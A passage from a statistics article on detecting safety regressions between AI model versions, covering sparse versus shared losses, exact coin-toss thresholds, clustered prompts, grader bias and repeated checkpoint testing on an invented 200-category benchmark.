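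The table is not suitable for planning an evaluation, because the theory describes what happens as p grows without limit. If five of 200 categories shift by 1.5 standard deviations, a maximum test detects the change only about 15% of the time. Donoho and Jin give a more extreme example, in which 100,000 out of ten billion scores shift by 1.5 standard deviations. That change lies on the detectable side of the boundary, but the expected excess at the best significance level is 2.29, still below the approximate threshold of 2.50.

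Simple sums work well once more than about √p categories are affected, or 14 out of 200, and there is less need to search for the affected ones. If k categories shift by the same amount in the same direction, the signal-to-noise ratio of the sum is k/√p times the shift. This factor is less than 1 when k is below √p and rises to 14 when all 200 categories shift, so a shift of 0.2 is enough for the pooled test in the invented benchmark. Donoho and Jin prove that Fisher's method, which is also a sum, cannot detect changes in fewer than about √p categories if the shifts are no larger than √(2 log p).

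### Ten yes-or-no items

A normal score has no upper limit, but a category of ten items can lose at most ten. Donoho and Kipnis (2020) study a setting closer to flips in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*. They compare two lists of counts, such as how often two authors use each word, when only a few unknown entries differ. If one list contains the downward flips in each category and the other the upward flips, their p-value for each category is the two-sided version of the coin-toss calculation.

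Their results depend on whether the typical count is well above or below log p. With 200 categories, log p is 5.3, and the invented benchmark has about one flip per category, so its counts are low. If one of the 200 categories is affected, the boundary is log₂ 200, or 7.6 extra downward flips, because the probability of that many heads in a row is 1/200. If five are affected, higher criticism needs about 2.5 extra downward flips in each, and a test on the smallest p-value needs about 3.7. With low counts, higher criticism is better than the smallest p-value unless only one of the 200 categories is affected. These figures are again limits for large p. Donoho and Kipnis also suspect that another test could do better when the expected counts are far below one.

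A stricter limit applies when there is too little data about each effect. *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression* (Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin, 2013) studies models that predict a yes-or-no outcome from many variables. If each variable affects too few of the outcomes, every test becomes powerless as the problem grows, however strong the effects are. This does not happen with normally distributed outcomes, where tests can always detect a strong enough effect.

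Suppose each category had only one item, and half the categories became completely unsafe while the other half became completely safe. If all the items flipped, half would get worse and half would get better, as if fair coin tosses had decided the directions. Stronger changes would not help, because one item cannot show whether its category changes consistently. With several items per category, a consistent change produces a run of flips in the same direction. That run must be longer than the longest one chance would produce among p categories, so n has to grow at least as fast as log₂ p.

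Despite this limit, a pooled test could detect a loss shared by all categories, even with one item per category. Mukherjee and colleagues judge tests by their worst case, which includes changes in unknown places and directions, and a shared loss is much easier to detect.

### Leaving out categories that cannot reach significance

The Bonferroni correction is needlessly strict when flips are rare. It divides the permitted false alarm rate by 200 even when most categories have too few flips to produce a small p-value. A category with two flips can't have a p-value below 1/4, so it can't cause a false alarm at any reasonable threshold.

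Robert Tarone published a correction in 1990 that leaves such categories out. For each whole number K, starting from 1, the analyst counts the categories whose smallest possible p-value, which is (1/2)^m for a category with m flips, is at most 0.05/K. The analyst stops at the first K for which the count is no larger than K, then tests those categories at a threshold of 0.05/K. The false alarm rate stays at or below 5% because at most K categories could pass the threshold, and each does so by chance with a probability of at most 0.05/K. The analyst can choose the categories after seeing the data because the choice depends only on the number of flips, not on their directions.

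Tarone's correction does not help with a small shared loss. In the invented benchmark, a category needs at least five flips to be testable even at K = 1, and the number of categories with that many averages only 1/3 out of 200. The power is at most 2.4%, which is the power of testing without any correction. But the method can help a lot when the loss is concentrated in a few categories.

### Five damaged categories

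Suppose five of the 200 categories have six downward flips each and no upward ones. The other 195 have not truly changed, and together they have 97 flips in each direction, with no more than four in any one category.

Each damaged category has a p-value of 1/64, or 0.0156, far above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00025. Tarone's correction also misses them, but narrowly. It uses the smallest K for which at most K categories could pass the threshold. At K = 3 the threshold is 0.0167, and all five categories could pass, which is too many. At K = 4 the threshold drops to 0.0125, and none of them can pass. With seven downward flips in each, the correction would stop at K = 5 with a threshold of 0.01, and all five categories would be significant at 1/128, or 0.0078. The ordinary Bonferroni correction would need twelve flips, which a category of ten items cannot have.

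Oddly, Tarone's correction would raise an alarm if only three categories had six downward flips, because K would then be 3 and the p-value of 0.0156 would fall below the threshold of 0.0167. The maximum test has the same weakness because it uses only the worst result, and a result that bad is more likely to occur by chance when more categories have many flips. If the direction of each flip is treated as a coin toss, the test's p-value is 0.046 with three such categories and 0.076 with five.

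| Test | Result with five damaged categories |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni, Tarone or Benjamini–Hochberg | No significant category |
| Maximum test | p = 0.076 |
| Pooled test | p = 0.026 |
| Sum-of-squares test | p below 0.0001 |
| Higher criticism, threshold from coin tosses | p about one in a billion |

The pooled test does better than expected for a sparse case because the damaged categories together lose 30 items, or 1.5% of the benchmark. If only two categories were damaged, the test would probably miss the damage.

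Higher criticism gives a very small p-value only if the analyst simulates its null distribution. The statistic is 1.07, well below the large-sample value of 1.8. The formula uses 200/64, or about three, as the expected number of p-values of 1/64 or less from an unchanged model. But only the five categories with six flips could produce one, so the expected number is actually 0.08. When the analyst keeps the number of flips in each category fixed and chooses each flip's direction by coin toss, the statistic reaches 1.07 only if all 30 flips in those five categories go down, which has probability (1/2)³⁰.

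Even without these tests, a developer would notice a drop of 60 percentage points in five categories. The example shows that finding no significant category does not mean such a drop could be due to chance.

### Running two tests together

A developer seldom knows in advance whether a regression will be dense or sparse, so it makes sense to run a test for each.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues combine a sum-of-squares test with a maximum test. They prove that the two statistics become independent as p grows, provided the correlations are not too strong. Intuitively, the largest of many squared changes is only a small part of their sum, so knowing one statistic reveals little about the other. The combined test raises an alarm if the smaller of the two p-values is below

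1 − √(1 − 0.05) = 0.0253.

The Bonferroni correction would use 0.025 and not require independence, so the theorem makes almost no practical difference for this rule. The theorem is mainly useful for rules that use both p-values at once.

The combined test has at least as much power as either part would have alone at about half the false alarm rate. But the published combination uses a sum of squares and a squared maximum, which both ignore direction, so its power would be only about 0.09 in the invented benchmark. Replacing the sum of squares with the pooled test raises this to at least 0.81, compared with 0.88 for the pooled test alone. The developer would need about 23% more items to get back to 0.88. Chow and Teugels had already proved the independence of a plain sum and a maximum in 1978, for independent values with the same distribution.

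### Merging the p-values

The rule based on the smaller p-value ignores the other one, even if both are fairly small. In work on the mix of microbes in the human body, Li, Xue and colleagues (2023) instead combine the p-values of a maximum test and a sum-of-squares test (*Power-Enhanced Two-Sample Mean Tests for High-Dimensional Compositional Data*). One of their two methods for this is Fisher's. If the two tests are independent, Fisher's method raises an alarm at the 5% level when both p-values are 0.09.

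The other method is the Cauchy combination, which Liu and Xie introduced in 2020. With equal weights, it calculates

C = ½ tan((0.5 − p_M)π) + ½ tan((0.5 − p_Q)π)

and converts C back into a p-value, 1/2 − arctan(C)/π. The tangent turns a small p-value into a very large number, so the smallest p-value usually dominates the sum. Extreme values of a Cauchy distribution are so common that correlation between the tests has little effect on the probability of a very large C. The method is therefore useful for tests that overlap.

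The sparse example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Merging the pooled p-value of 0.026 with the maximum test's 0.076 gives:

| Rule | Combined p-value |
|---|---|
| Smaller of the two | 0.052 |
| Cauchy combination | 0.039 |
| Fisher's method | 0.014 |

Fisher's method gives the smallest value because both tests point towards a loss. However, it assumes the tests are independent, which is doubtful here because the same 30 flips contribute to both. Its value of 0.014 is therefore somewhat too low.

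Zhang and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Rank-based Tests for High Dimensional Mean Problems*, use the Cauchy combination with rank-based tests, which suit data with extreme values. They argue that it has at least as much power as the rule based on the smaller p-value, and their simulations show the largest benefit when the number of changed variables is neither very small nor very large. On some data sets, though, only the smaller-p-value rule raises an alarm. For example, it does so when the p-values are 0.025 and 0.9, but the Cauchy combination gives about 0.065, which is too large. One-sided tests can easily produce such pairs when a few categories get much worse and many others improve. Like Stouffer's method, the Cauchy combination also fails on the 200 categories' one-sided p-values, because many of them are exactly 1.

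### Covering the patterns in between

Sums and maxima suit opposite extremes, and several methods add tests for the patterns in between. Xu and colleagues (2016) use the plain sum, the sum of squares, and sums of higher powers, which give more weight to the largest changes. An infinite power corresponds to the maximum. Their combined test takes the smallest p-value among these, with a threshold adjusted for picking the smallest. He and colleagues (2021) remove the products of observations with themselves, as Chen and Qin did for squares. The resulting statistics are independent in large samples, which makes the combined threshold easy to calculate.

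Ma, Feng and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive L-statistics for high dimensional test problem*, point out that researchers usually limit these methods to powers of 2, 4, 6 and infinity, because high powers take a lot of computation and odd powers can miss changes that cancel. A safety test should include odd powers, because the first power is the best one for detecting a shared loss. High even powers also need many flips in the same category. The invented benchmark has on average 90 pairs of flips within categories, but only about four sets of four and 0.04 sets of six.

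Another test adds up only the k largest squared t-statistics. It is the maximum test when k is 1 and the sum of squares when k is p. Zhang derived this statistic as the likelihood ratio test for independent normal variables when exactly k of them have changed. In the sparse example, adding the five largest squared losses instead of using only the largest lowers the p-value from 0.076 to about one in a billion, which is also the p-value from higher criticism. In Zhang's power calculations, a k above 1 also does better when several variables have changed.

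Since k is usually unknown, Ma and colleagues calculate the statistic for many values of k and merge the p-values with the Cauchy combination. They prove that a statistic with a small, fixed k is independent of one whose k grows with the data. For small k, they get p-values by randomly reversing the signs of the centred observations, because the theoretical thresholds become accurate too slowly. Their guarantee of high power for a fixed k requires the k largest squared shifts to average more than 2 log p. At least one of those shifts is then large enough for the maximum test to detect, so the guarantee alone doesn't prove an advantage over that test. The advantage appears in their simulations and in Zhang's calculations.

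Fan, Liao and Yao (2015) try to detect sparse changes as well, without having to correct for a second test. Their power enhancement method adds a term to an ordinary sum-type statistic that includes only changes above a high threshold. If nothing has changed, the extra term is almost certainly zero in large samples, so the original alarm threshold remains valid. If one category changes a lot, the extra term becomes large and triggers an alarm.

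With ten items per category, the extra term no longer adds power without also adding false alarms. Its usual cut-off is log log n × √(log p) standard deviations, which is only 1.9 for n = 10 and p = 200. If the scores were normal, about eleven unchanged categories would exceed that by chance. With more data, the cut-off can be too high. Feng, Jiang and colleagues show that it eventually rises above changes that a maximum test would detect, so the extra term stays at zero and adds no power.

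### The price of not knowing the pattern

The cost of covering more patterns is easiest to see with a Bonferroni correction. Suppose a developer adds other tests to the pooled test and divides the 5% false alarm rate equally among them. If the regression turns out to be the small shared loss in the invented benchmark, the pooled test's own contribution to the power is:

| Number of tests | False alarm rate for the pooled test | Power of the pooled test |
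|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.51 |

These normal approximations overstate the correction needed for running several tests when the tests overlap. For example, the sums of the 19 and the 20 largest squared changes nearly always give the same result, so treating them as separate tests loses power. An analyst can avoid this by simulating many data sets in which a coin toss sets the direction of each flip, running every test on each data set, and recording the smallest p-value. The distribution of those smallest values gives the correct threshold for the whole set of tests.

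The 5% false alarm rate also doesn't have to be split equally. A developer who mainly expects a shared loss could allow the pooled test a 4% false alarm rate and a test for sparse losses 1%. The pooled test would then have a power of 0.86, only slightly less than on its own. The sparse test would miss moderate losses more often but could still detect a severe one, such as the loss in the example with five damaged categories, where higher criticism is significant at levels far stricter than 1%. The developer has to choose the split before seeing the results, or the overall false alarm rate will exceed 5%.

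## How is the false alarm rate kept at its stated level?

A test has its stated false alarm rate only if its threshold comes from the right null distribution. The usual formulas for that distribution assume many flips in each category and independent items, and a detailed safety benchmark often has neither. A threshold that is too low leads developers to investigate regressions that don't exist, while one that is too high causes the test to miss real regressions with no sign of the problem in its output.

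### Fisher's method with one flip per category

The chi-squared threshold for Fisher's method assumes each category's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each category's term, −2 ln(p), then averages 2, so the total for 200 categories averages 400. The threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is about 448.

But exact p-values from a handful of flips take only a few values. A category with one flip has a p-value of 1/2 if the flip goes down and 1 if it goes up, so it adds either 1.39 or nothing. These are the averages for an unchanged model in the invented benchmark:

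| Flips in the category | Share of categories | Possible p-values | Average of −2 ln(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 1/2, 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 19% | 1/4, 3/4, 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 6% | 1/8, 1/2, 7/8, 1 | 1.14 |
| 4 or more | 1% | five or more values | 1.25 |

The weighted average is 0.54 per category, so the total averages about 108, with a standard deviation of about 12. The threshold of 448 is almost 30 standard deviations above that average. Even if all 200 expected flips went down, the total would be 277. The test cannot raise an alarm with fewer than 323 downward flips.

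Kübler and colleagues checked Fisher's method by simulation and found that its false alarm rate was only slightly below the stated level. Their simulated tasks had between 500 and 10,000 items and a flip rate of 10%, so even the smallest had about 50 flips. They attributed the discrepancy to the discreteness of the p-values, the same effect that keeps the test from working here.

When the null distribution is correct, the statistic performs almost as well as the pooled test, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.80 compared with 2.83 in the invented benchmark.

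### Tossing coins to find the threshold

The coin-toss simulation from the max-drop test gives the correct distribution for any statistic built from flips, including Fisher's and the sum of squares. For a category with m flips, the simulation draws the number of downward flips from a binomial distribution with m tosses and probability 1/2.

The p-value should be

(1 + number of simulated values at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + number of simulations).

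Adding one counts the real data as one of the possible outcomes, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below the stated level for any number of simulations. Kübler and colleagues don't add one, so their table gives some max-drop p-values as zero. The number of simulations also limits how small a p-value can get. With 999 simulations, it can't fall below 0.001, so it can't reach a threshold of 0.00025.

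A quicker remedy is the mid-p-value, which Oliver Lancaster proposed in 1961. It counts only half the probability of the observed result. A category with one downward flip has a p-value of 1/4 instead of 1/2, and a category without flips has 1/2 instead of 1. Under the null hypothesis, mid-p-values average 1/2, as continuous p-values do.

In the pooled test with 200 flips, using the mid-p-value lowers the threshold from 113 downward flips to 112. This raises the power from 0.86 to 0.89, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 5.2%, so mid-p-values do not strictly guarantee the stated rate.

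Mid-p-values are never exactly 1, so Stouffer's method and the Cauchy combination no longer fail on them. But when flips are rare, mid-p-values still vary too little for the standard reference distributions. Fisher's total then averages about 322 instead of 400, and Stouffer's sum of z-scores, divided by √200 and compared with the normal threshold of 1.645, would raise a false alarm only about 0.3% of the time. Tests that combine many small categories therefore still need simulation.

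### When the coin tosses are exact

Coin tossing gives an exact test if the items are independent and, within every category, each item is as likely to flip down as up. The test remains exact when a category contains some prompts on which the new model is worse and some on which it is better, provided the developer drew the prompts at random from a larger population in which the two kinds balance. Each drawn prompt is then equally likely to flip either way.

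If the prompts are fixed and only the answers vary, such a mixture makes the test too strict. For example, one prompt might always flip down and another always flip up. Their net loss is then always zero, whereas two coin tosses would give a net loss of 2 or −2 half the time. The true false alarm rate is therefore below the stated one, but the test has less power to detect a real regression.

The pooled test is also slightly too strict when whole categories change but the changes cancel. If 100 categories lose 10 points, 100 gain 10 points and 20% of items flip, the test's false alarm rate is about 4.6% by the normal approximation. An alarm here would be false only as a claim about the average change. Tests of the global null hypothesis should raise an alarm, because individual categories did change.

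Item-level sign flips need a stronger assumption when scores are averages over several answers. Each item's difference must be distributed symmetrically around zero, so that a loss of any size is as likely as a gain of the same size. An average change of zero is not enough. Suppose 90% of prompts become less safe by 0.1 and the other 10% become safer by 0.9. The average change is zero, but a category of ten prompts has a 35% chance of containing only the small losses. All ten differences are then losses, and the p-value is 1/1024.

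A sign-flip test on that category alone would therefore raise a false alarm at least 35% of the time. Across 2,000 items, the rate is close to 5% again because of the central limit theorem. The problem cannot arise when each item has one safe-or-unsafe answer, because every loss and every gain then has size 1.

### Normal approximations in small evaluations

Many evaluation reports use the normal distribution to calculate a separate confidence interval for each score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this practice in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem). They simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracy, and counted how often the standard 95% interval contained that accuracy. It did 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions.

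The approximation fails completely when a model gets every question right, because the estimated standard error is then zero. GPT-5.4 Thinking's score of 1.000 on extremism, for example, would have an error bar of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for single scores. If the category has 53 items, as guessed earlier from the published scores, that interval would run from about 93% to 100%.

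They found the same weakness in paired comparisons of two models and in evaluations with groups of related questions. For example, if three of ten items flip down and none flips up, the average loss is 0.3 and the usual paired standard error is 0.153, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.025, while the exact p-value is 0.125. They recommend Bayesian intervals for comparing models because the intervals performed well at every size they tried. A developer who needs a test but no interval can use the exact coin-toss calculation.

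Adding up flips first largely avoids the problem. With 200 flips, a normal threshold of 1.645 gives the pooled test a size of 5.2%.

### One factor behind every category

In the repeated-suite design, correlations between categories affect the shape of the null distribution for a sum-of-squares test. If the average losses are normally distributed, the sum of squares has the same distribution as

λ₁Z₁² + λ₂Z₂² + … + λₚZₚ²,

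where the Zs are independent standard normal values and the λs are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, meaning the variances along its independent directions of variation. Statisticians call this a chi-squared mixture. When many eigenvalues are of similar size, the central limit theorem makes the sum approximately normal. When one is much larger than the others, the sum behaves like a single squared normal value, which has a long right tail, and adding more categories does not make it normal.

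Suppose 200 categories have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.5 because one common factor affects them all. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 100.5, and the other 199 are 0.5 each. A threshold from the normal distribution, such as the one in Chen and Qin's test, is too low even if the analyst knows the covariances.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions Based on L2-Norm*, take the threshold from a chi-squared distribution instead. Their null distribution has the same limit as the mixture, whether that limit is normal or not. The analyst approximates the mixture by β times a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, choosing

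β = tr(Γ²) / tr(Γ) and d = tr(Γ)² / tr(Γ²)

so that the mean and the variance match, where Γ is again the covariance matrix. In the example d is about 4, compared with 200 if the categories were uncorrelated. Later versions of the method also match the skewness. These are the actual false alarm rates in the example, calculated for known covariances:

| Stated rate | Normal threshold | Chi-squared, matching mean and variance | Chi-squared, also matching skewness |
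|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The normal threshold does little harm at the 5% level. But at the stricter levels a developer needs when running many tests, the actual false alarm rate can be twenty times the stated one.

Real data can be this concentrated. *Adaptive two-sample test for high-dimensional data*, a research summary from the National University of Singapore, describes applying the method to 2,000 genes measured in 62 samples of normal and cancerous colon tissue. The estimated degrees of freedom were about six, and the p-value was 0.00098. A normal approximation would have given a p-value of roughly one in a million for the same result. The R package HDNRA implements the method and, according to R Documentation's *ts_zgzc2020*, also reports the estimated degrees of freedom, which show how far the data are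 from the normal case.

Covariance estimates are noisy when there are few repetitions. To account for this, *Two-sample Behrens–Fisher problems for high-dimensional data* (2022) divides the sum of squares by an estimate of its size and approximates the ratio with an F distribution. Its abstract reports that this test controlled the false alarm rate better than two competing tests in simulations.

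### Do safety scores share a factor?

There is evidence of a common factor, at least between models. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations to MultiJail, a set of 315 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. In a factor analysis of the safe-or-unsafe results, the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second. Models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others too. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, just above the researchers' threshold of 3 for treating safety as one-dimensional.

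Randomness in a model's answers can hide such a factor. When the researchers simulated data with a single true factor, the first component accounted for only 24% of the variance with one answer per prompt, but 73% with ten. A developer who looks for correlations in single runs may therefore wrongly conclude that there are none.

The factor describes how models differ from one another, so its effect on a test depends on the design. When a developer compares two fixed models on separate items, a general weakening of refusals is the shared loss the test is meant to detect, and it adds no noise. Rerunning the same two models with new random seeds should not produce the factor either, because each model answers each prompt independently of the other prompts.

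The factor does become noise when the training run varies. A researcher might train ten models with an old method and ten with a new one to see whether the new method reduces safety. Chance differences between training runs could then make all the categories rise and fall together, and a normal threshold for the sum of squares would be too low. The 61 configurations do not show how strong the factor would be in such a study, because they came from five model families and often included the same model at several levels of randomness.

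### Thresholds from the repetitions themselves

An analyst with repeated-suite data can run the test without estimating correlations by reversing the signs of all 200 category scores in a repetition together. This preserves the correlations between categories. The test is exact if a loss vector is as likely as its negative, which is true when both models produce answers in the same way. Ten repetitions give 1,024 sign patterns, but a sum of squares stays the same when every sign reverses, so it takes at most 512 distinct values and the p-value can't be below 1/512.

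Pengfei Wang's *Two-sample Behrens–Fisher problems for high-dimensional data* (2026) replaces sign reversals with random rotations. For paired data, the analyst draws a random vector (U₁, …, Uₙ) of length 1 and compares the observed sum of squares with the squared length of ΣUᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the loss vector from repetition i. Sign reversals are the special case in which every Uᵢ is 1/√n or −1/√n. With normally distributed data, the false alarm rate stays at or below the stated level for any number of categories, any correlations and as few as two repetitions. The possible p-values are also much more finely spaced than with sign reversals.

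For other data, Wang proves that the method becomes accurate as the number of repetitions, n, grows, but the bound on the error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/42). Halving the bound takes about four trillion times as many repetitions, so it gives no practical assurance for ten repetitions of a benchmark scored in whole flips. Wang presents the bound as theoretical and does not claim that the rate is the best possible.

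A bootstrap can also set the threshold. In *A Bootstrap Hypothesis Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors*, Giessing and Fan (2023) estimate the covariance matrix, draw many normal vectors with that covariance and calculate the test statistic for each one. The same procedure sets thresholds for the sum of squares, the maximum and statistics in between, and it does not require weak correlations.

It works best when correlations are strong. For light-tailed data, the guarantee for the sum of squares requires a certain ratio of eigenvalue sums to be much smaller than the sixth root of n, the number of repetitions. For 200 uncorrelated categories of equal variance, that ratio is about 14, and the sixth root of n only reaches 14 at about eight million repetitions. With correlations of 0.5, the ratio falls to about 2, which the sixth root of n reaches at about 60 repetitions.

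With ten repetitions of uncorrelated categories, the estimated covariance matrix captures variation in only nine directions. The bootstrap threshold for the sum of squares is then about 340 instead of 234, so the test would almost never raise an alarm. Giessing and Fan warn that the actual and stated levels can differ for this reason, and one of their corrections uses known structure in the covariance matrix. For example, an analyst who knows that the categories are uncorrelated needs to estimate only the variances.

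### Splitting the sample

Choosing among these approximations requires a judgement about whether 200 categories are "many" compared with the number of repetitions. Kim and Ramdas (2020), in *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics*, designed a test that does not need this judgement. It has three steps:

1. Divide the repetitions into two halves and average the loss vectors in the second half.
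2. Multiply each loss vector in the first half by that average, category by category, and add up the products. This gives one number per repetition.
3. Apply an ordinary one-sided t-test to those numbers.

If the model has changed, both halves tend to show the same pattern of gains and losses, and the numbers are positive on average. If it has not changed, the second half gives only a random direction, and the average of the numbers is approximately normal for any number of categories. The strong common factor that makes the normal threshold inaccurate for a sum of squares does not make it inaccurate here.

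The test uses only products between the halves and discards those within each half, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √2. For a sum-of-squares test, a ratio of 4.7 would fall to 3.3, and power would fall from about 0.99 to about 0.95. A ratio of 2.8 would fall to 2.0, and power would fall from 0.88 to about 0.64. A developer would need about 41% more repetitions to make up the loss. Kim and Ramdas tried to remove the factor but could not, and they leave open whether it is unavoidable.

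The normal approximation still requires a reasonable number of repetitions. With ten, the t-test uses only five numbers, and a normal threshold of 1.645 would give a false alarm rate of 8.8% for normally distributed data. The correct threshold, from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, is 2.13. The result also depends on how the analyst divides the repetitions, so the analyst has to fix the division in advance.

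### Items that flip together

Every calculation for separate items so far has assumed that the items are independent, but prompt writers often reuse material. They may put the same jailbreak template around requests from every category, or count ten paraphrases of one request as ten items. If the new model handles that template or request differently, many items flip in the same direction.

Survey statisticians measure the effect of such clusters with the design effect,

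1 + (g − 1)ρ,

where g is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between two items in the same cluster. The variance of the total grows by this factor.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the formula on real evaluation results. Variants of the same template in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, had a correlation of about 0.74. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and a standard 95% interval contained the target score only 51% of the time. The formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but it grew by a factor of 3.5 in held-out data. Most of the difference arose because the 100 templates were drawn without replacement from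 a small pool, which made the 100-template score unusually precise.

Programming tasks from the same software repository had a correlation of 0.037, or 0.012 after adjusting for task difficulty. Qiu's figures are for single models' scores. Comparing two models on the same items cancels much of the shared difficulty, so the correlation between flips could well be lower than 0.74, even for paraphrases.

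Small correlations can still matter when clusters are large. In the invented benchmark, suppose the developer wrote ten templates and used each of them once in all 200 categories. These are the consequences for a pooled test with a stated size of 5%, by the normal approximation:

| Cluster | Correlation between losses | Design effect | Actual false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 paraphrases of one request | 0.2 | 2.8 | 16% |
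| 200 uses of one template | 0.01 | 3.0 | 17% |
| 200 uses of one template | 0.05 | 11 | 31% |

A correlation of 0.01, which is easy to overlook, means that the change in the safety rate varies between templates with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Some templates have become a little more effective against the new model and others a little less, with no change on average. This variation is noise if the ten templates stand for all the jailbreaks that users might try, but not if the developer cares only about those ten.

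The solution is to reverse signs by cluster, just as a category-level test reverses them by category. The test is exact if the clusters are independent and each cluster's pattern of flips is as likely as the same pattern with every sign reversed. In the example with a correlation of 0.01, this test lowers the power to detect the 2-point loss from 0.88 to about 0.50 at best, because 2,000 items that share ten templates contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

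As with categories, the number of clusters limits how small the p-value can be, and with only four clusters it can never be as low as 5%. Other methods that rely on the clusters also work poorly when there are few. Qiu resampled whole sources to calculate 95% intervals, which contained the target 85% of the time in the design with ten templates, 53% of the time with two repositories, and never with one.

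A developer with too few clusters can use earlier evaluations to estimate the correlation within clusters. In Qiu's tests, multiplying the ordinary standard error by the square root of a design effect estimated on other data restored coverage for single-answer scores to between 93% and 98%. For a release test, the developer could estimate the design effect from comparisons between previous versions of the model. In the invented benchmark, a design effect of 3.0 would raise the p-value for 120 downward and 80 upward flips from 0.003 to about 0.05.

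Cluster-level sign flips also don't work if every template appears in every category and prompts in the same category tend to flip together as well, because the items can't then be divided into independent groups. This is easier to prevent when writing the prompts, by using each template in only one or a few categories.

### Errors by the grader

A grader that makes random mistakes on both models' answers adds upward and downward flips in equal numbers. This lowers the test's power but leaves the false alarm rate unchanged. The false alarm rate can rise if the grader treats the two models differently, perhaps because the new one phrases its refusals in an unfamiliar way.

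Suppose the models are equally safe, but the grader wrongly marks an extra 1% of the new model's answers as unsafe. In the invented benchmark, the pooled test would then raise a false alarm about 41% of the time, or more than 99% of the time with ten times as many items. No permutation or simulation corrects this, because the grader's errors make the flips unbalanced.

An error of that size is hard to rule out. Zhang, Patel and colleagues compared their automated grader, GPT-5.2, with two human evaluators on 300 responses and found 93% to 97% agreement on whether a response was safe. That is good by the standards of the field, but disagreement of 3% to 7% is larger than the 2-point loss in the example, and the overall rate does not show whether the errors fall equally on both models. The researchers also cite earlier findings that graders can be biased when they share a model family with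 the system they grade, which is common when developers evaluate their own models.

Having people regrade the flips without knowing which model wrote each answer removes most of the bias. In the invented benchmark, this means regrading only about 200 items, a tenth of the total. Regrading the flips cannot recover those that the original grader missed by giving two different answers the same grade.

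### Testing every checkpoint

A developer may test dozens of checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, 20 independent comparisons of unchanged models have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. If all 20 checkpoints are compared with the same stored answers from the old model, the comparisons share half of their noise and that chance is about 34%. An unlucky set of old answers then causes several false alarms together.

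The developer can divide the 5% among checkpoints in advance, just as among several statistics. This error budget keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5% even if the comparisons are dependent. Equal shares for 20 checkpoints would lower the pooled test's power in the invented benchmark to 0.51. A better split reserves half the budget for the version that the developer intends to release and shares the rest among the other 19, which keeps the power of the test on the release version at 0.81.

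If the number of checkpoints is unknown, each test can use half of what remains of the 5% false alarm rate, so the first test uses 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, but the power at the tenth checkpoint is only about 0.14.

Running several tests on each checkpoint also raises the false alarm rate. If the developer raises an alarm whenever the pooled, max-drop or Fisher test gives a p-value below 5%, the false alarm rate for a single checkpoint is at most about 10% with ten items per category. The limit is 10% rather than the 15% expected from adding three 5% rates, because Fisher's method with its usual threshold adds no false alarms.

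Comparing each version only with the one before it uses part of the false alarm budget on tests that are unlikely to detect a gradual decline. Suppose five successive updates each lower the safety rate by half a percentage point. On the invented benchmark with 10% of items flipping, the pooled test would detect any given step about 17% of the time. A single comparison between the first and last versions would detect the total loss of 2.5 points about 97% of the time, or somewhat less often if more than 10% of items flipped between those two versions.

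The false alarm rate also rises when a developer finds the results inconclusive, adds more prompts and tests again. Testing at 5% both halfway through and at the end raises the rate to about 8%, and further looks raise it more. Anytime-valid tests allow any number of looks without raising the rate. A simple version treats the flips as a series of bets. The analyst starts with 1 unit of capital and, for each flip in turn, multiplies it by 1.2 if the flip goes down and by 0.8 if it goes up.

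If flips are fair coin tosses, the capital does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, by a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939. The developer can therefore check after every flip, stop as soon as the capital reaches 20, and still have a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

With 120 downward and 80 upward flips, the capital ends at 56. In the invented benchmark, it reaches 20 at some point about 76% of the time, while a single exact test at the end has a power of 0.86. These figures assume the analyst chose the stake of 0.2 in advance, which is the best choice when 60% of flips go down. A poorly chosen stake would lower the power but not affect the false alarm rate.

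The bets can continue from one checkpoint to the next as long as the flips are still fair given everything that came before. Reusing stored answers breaks this condition. Suppose a checkpoint gave an unsafe answer to a prompt by bad luck, so the item flipped down. If that answer is reused in the next comparison, the item tends to flip back up, because the next checkpoint will probably answer safely. The developer therefore needs new answers from both models for each comparison, and new prompts if the conclusion is to apply beyond the benchmark's prompts.

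## Which test has the most power, and how many items are needed?

A test can gain power by allowing more false alarms. The pooled test detects the regression in the invented benchmark 88% of the time at a false alarm rate of 5%, but it would detect it 96% of the time at 15% and only 60% of the time at 0.5%. Comparing the power of two tests therefore means little unless both have the same false alarm rate.

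### Rules for a fair comparison

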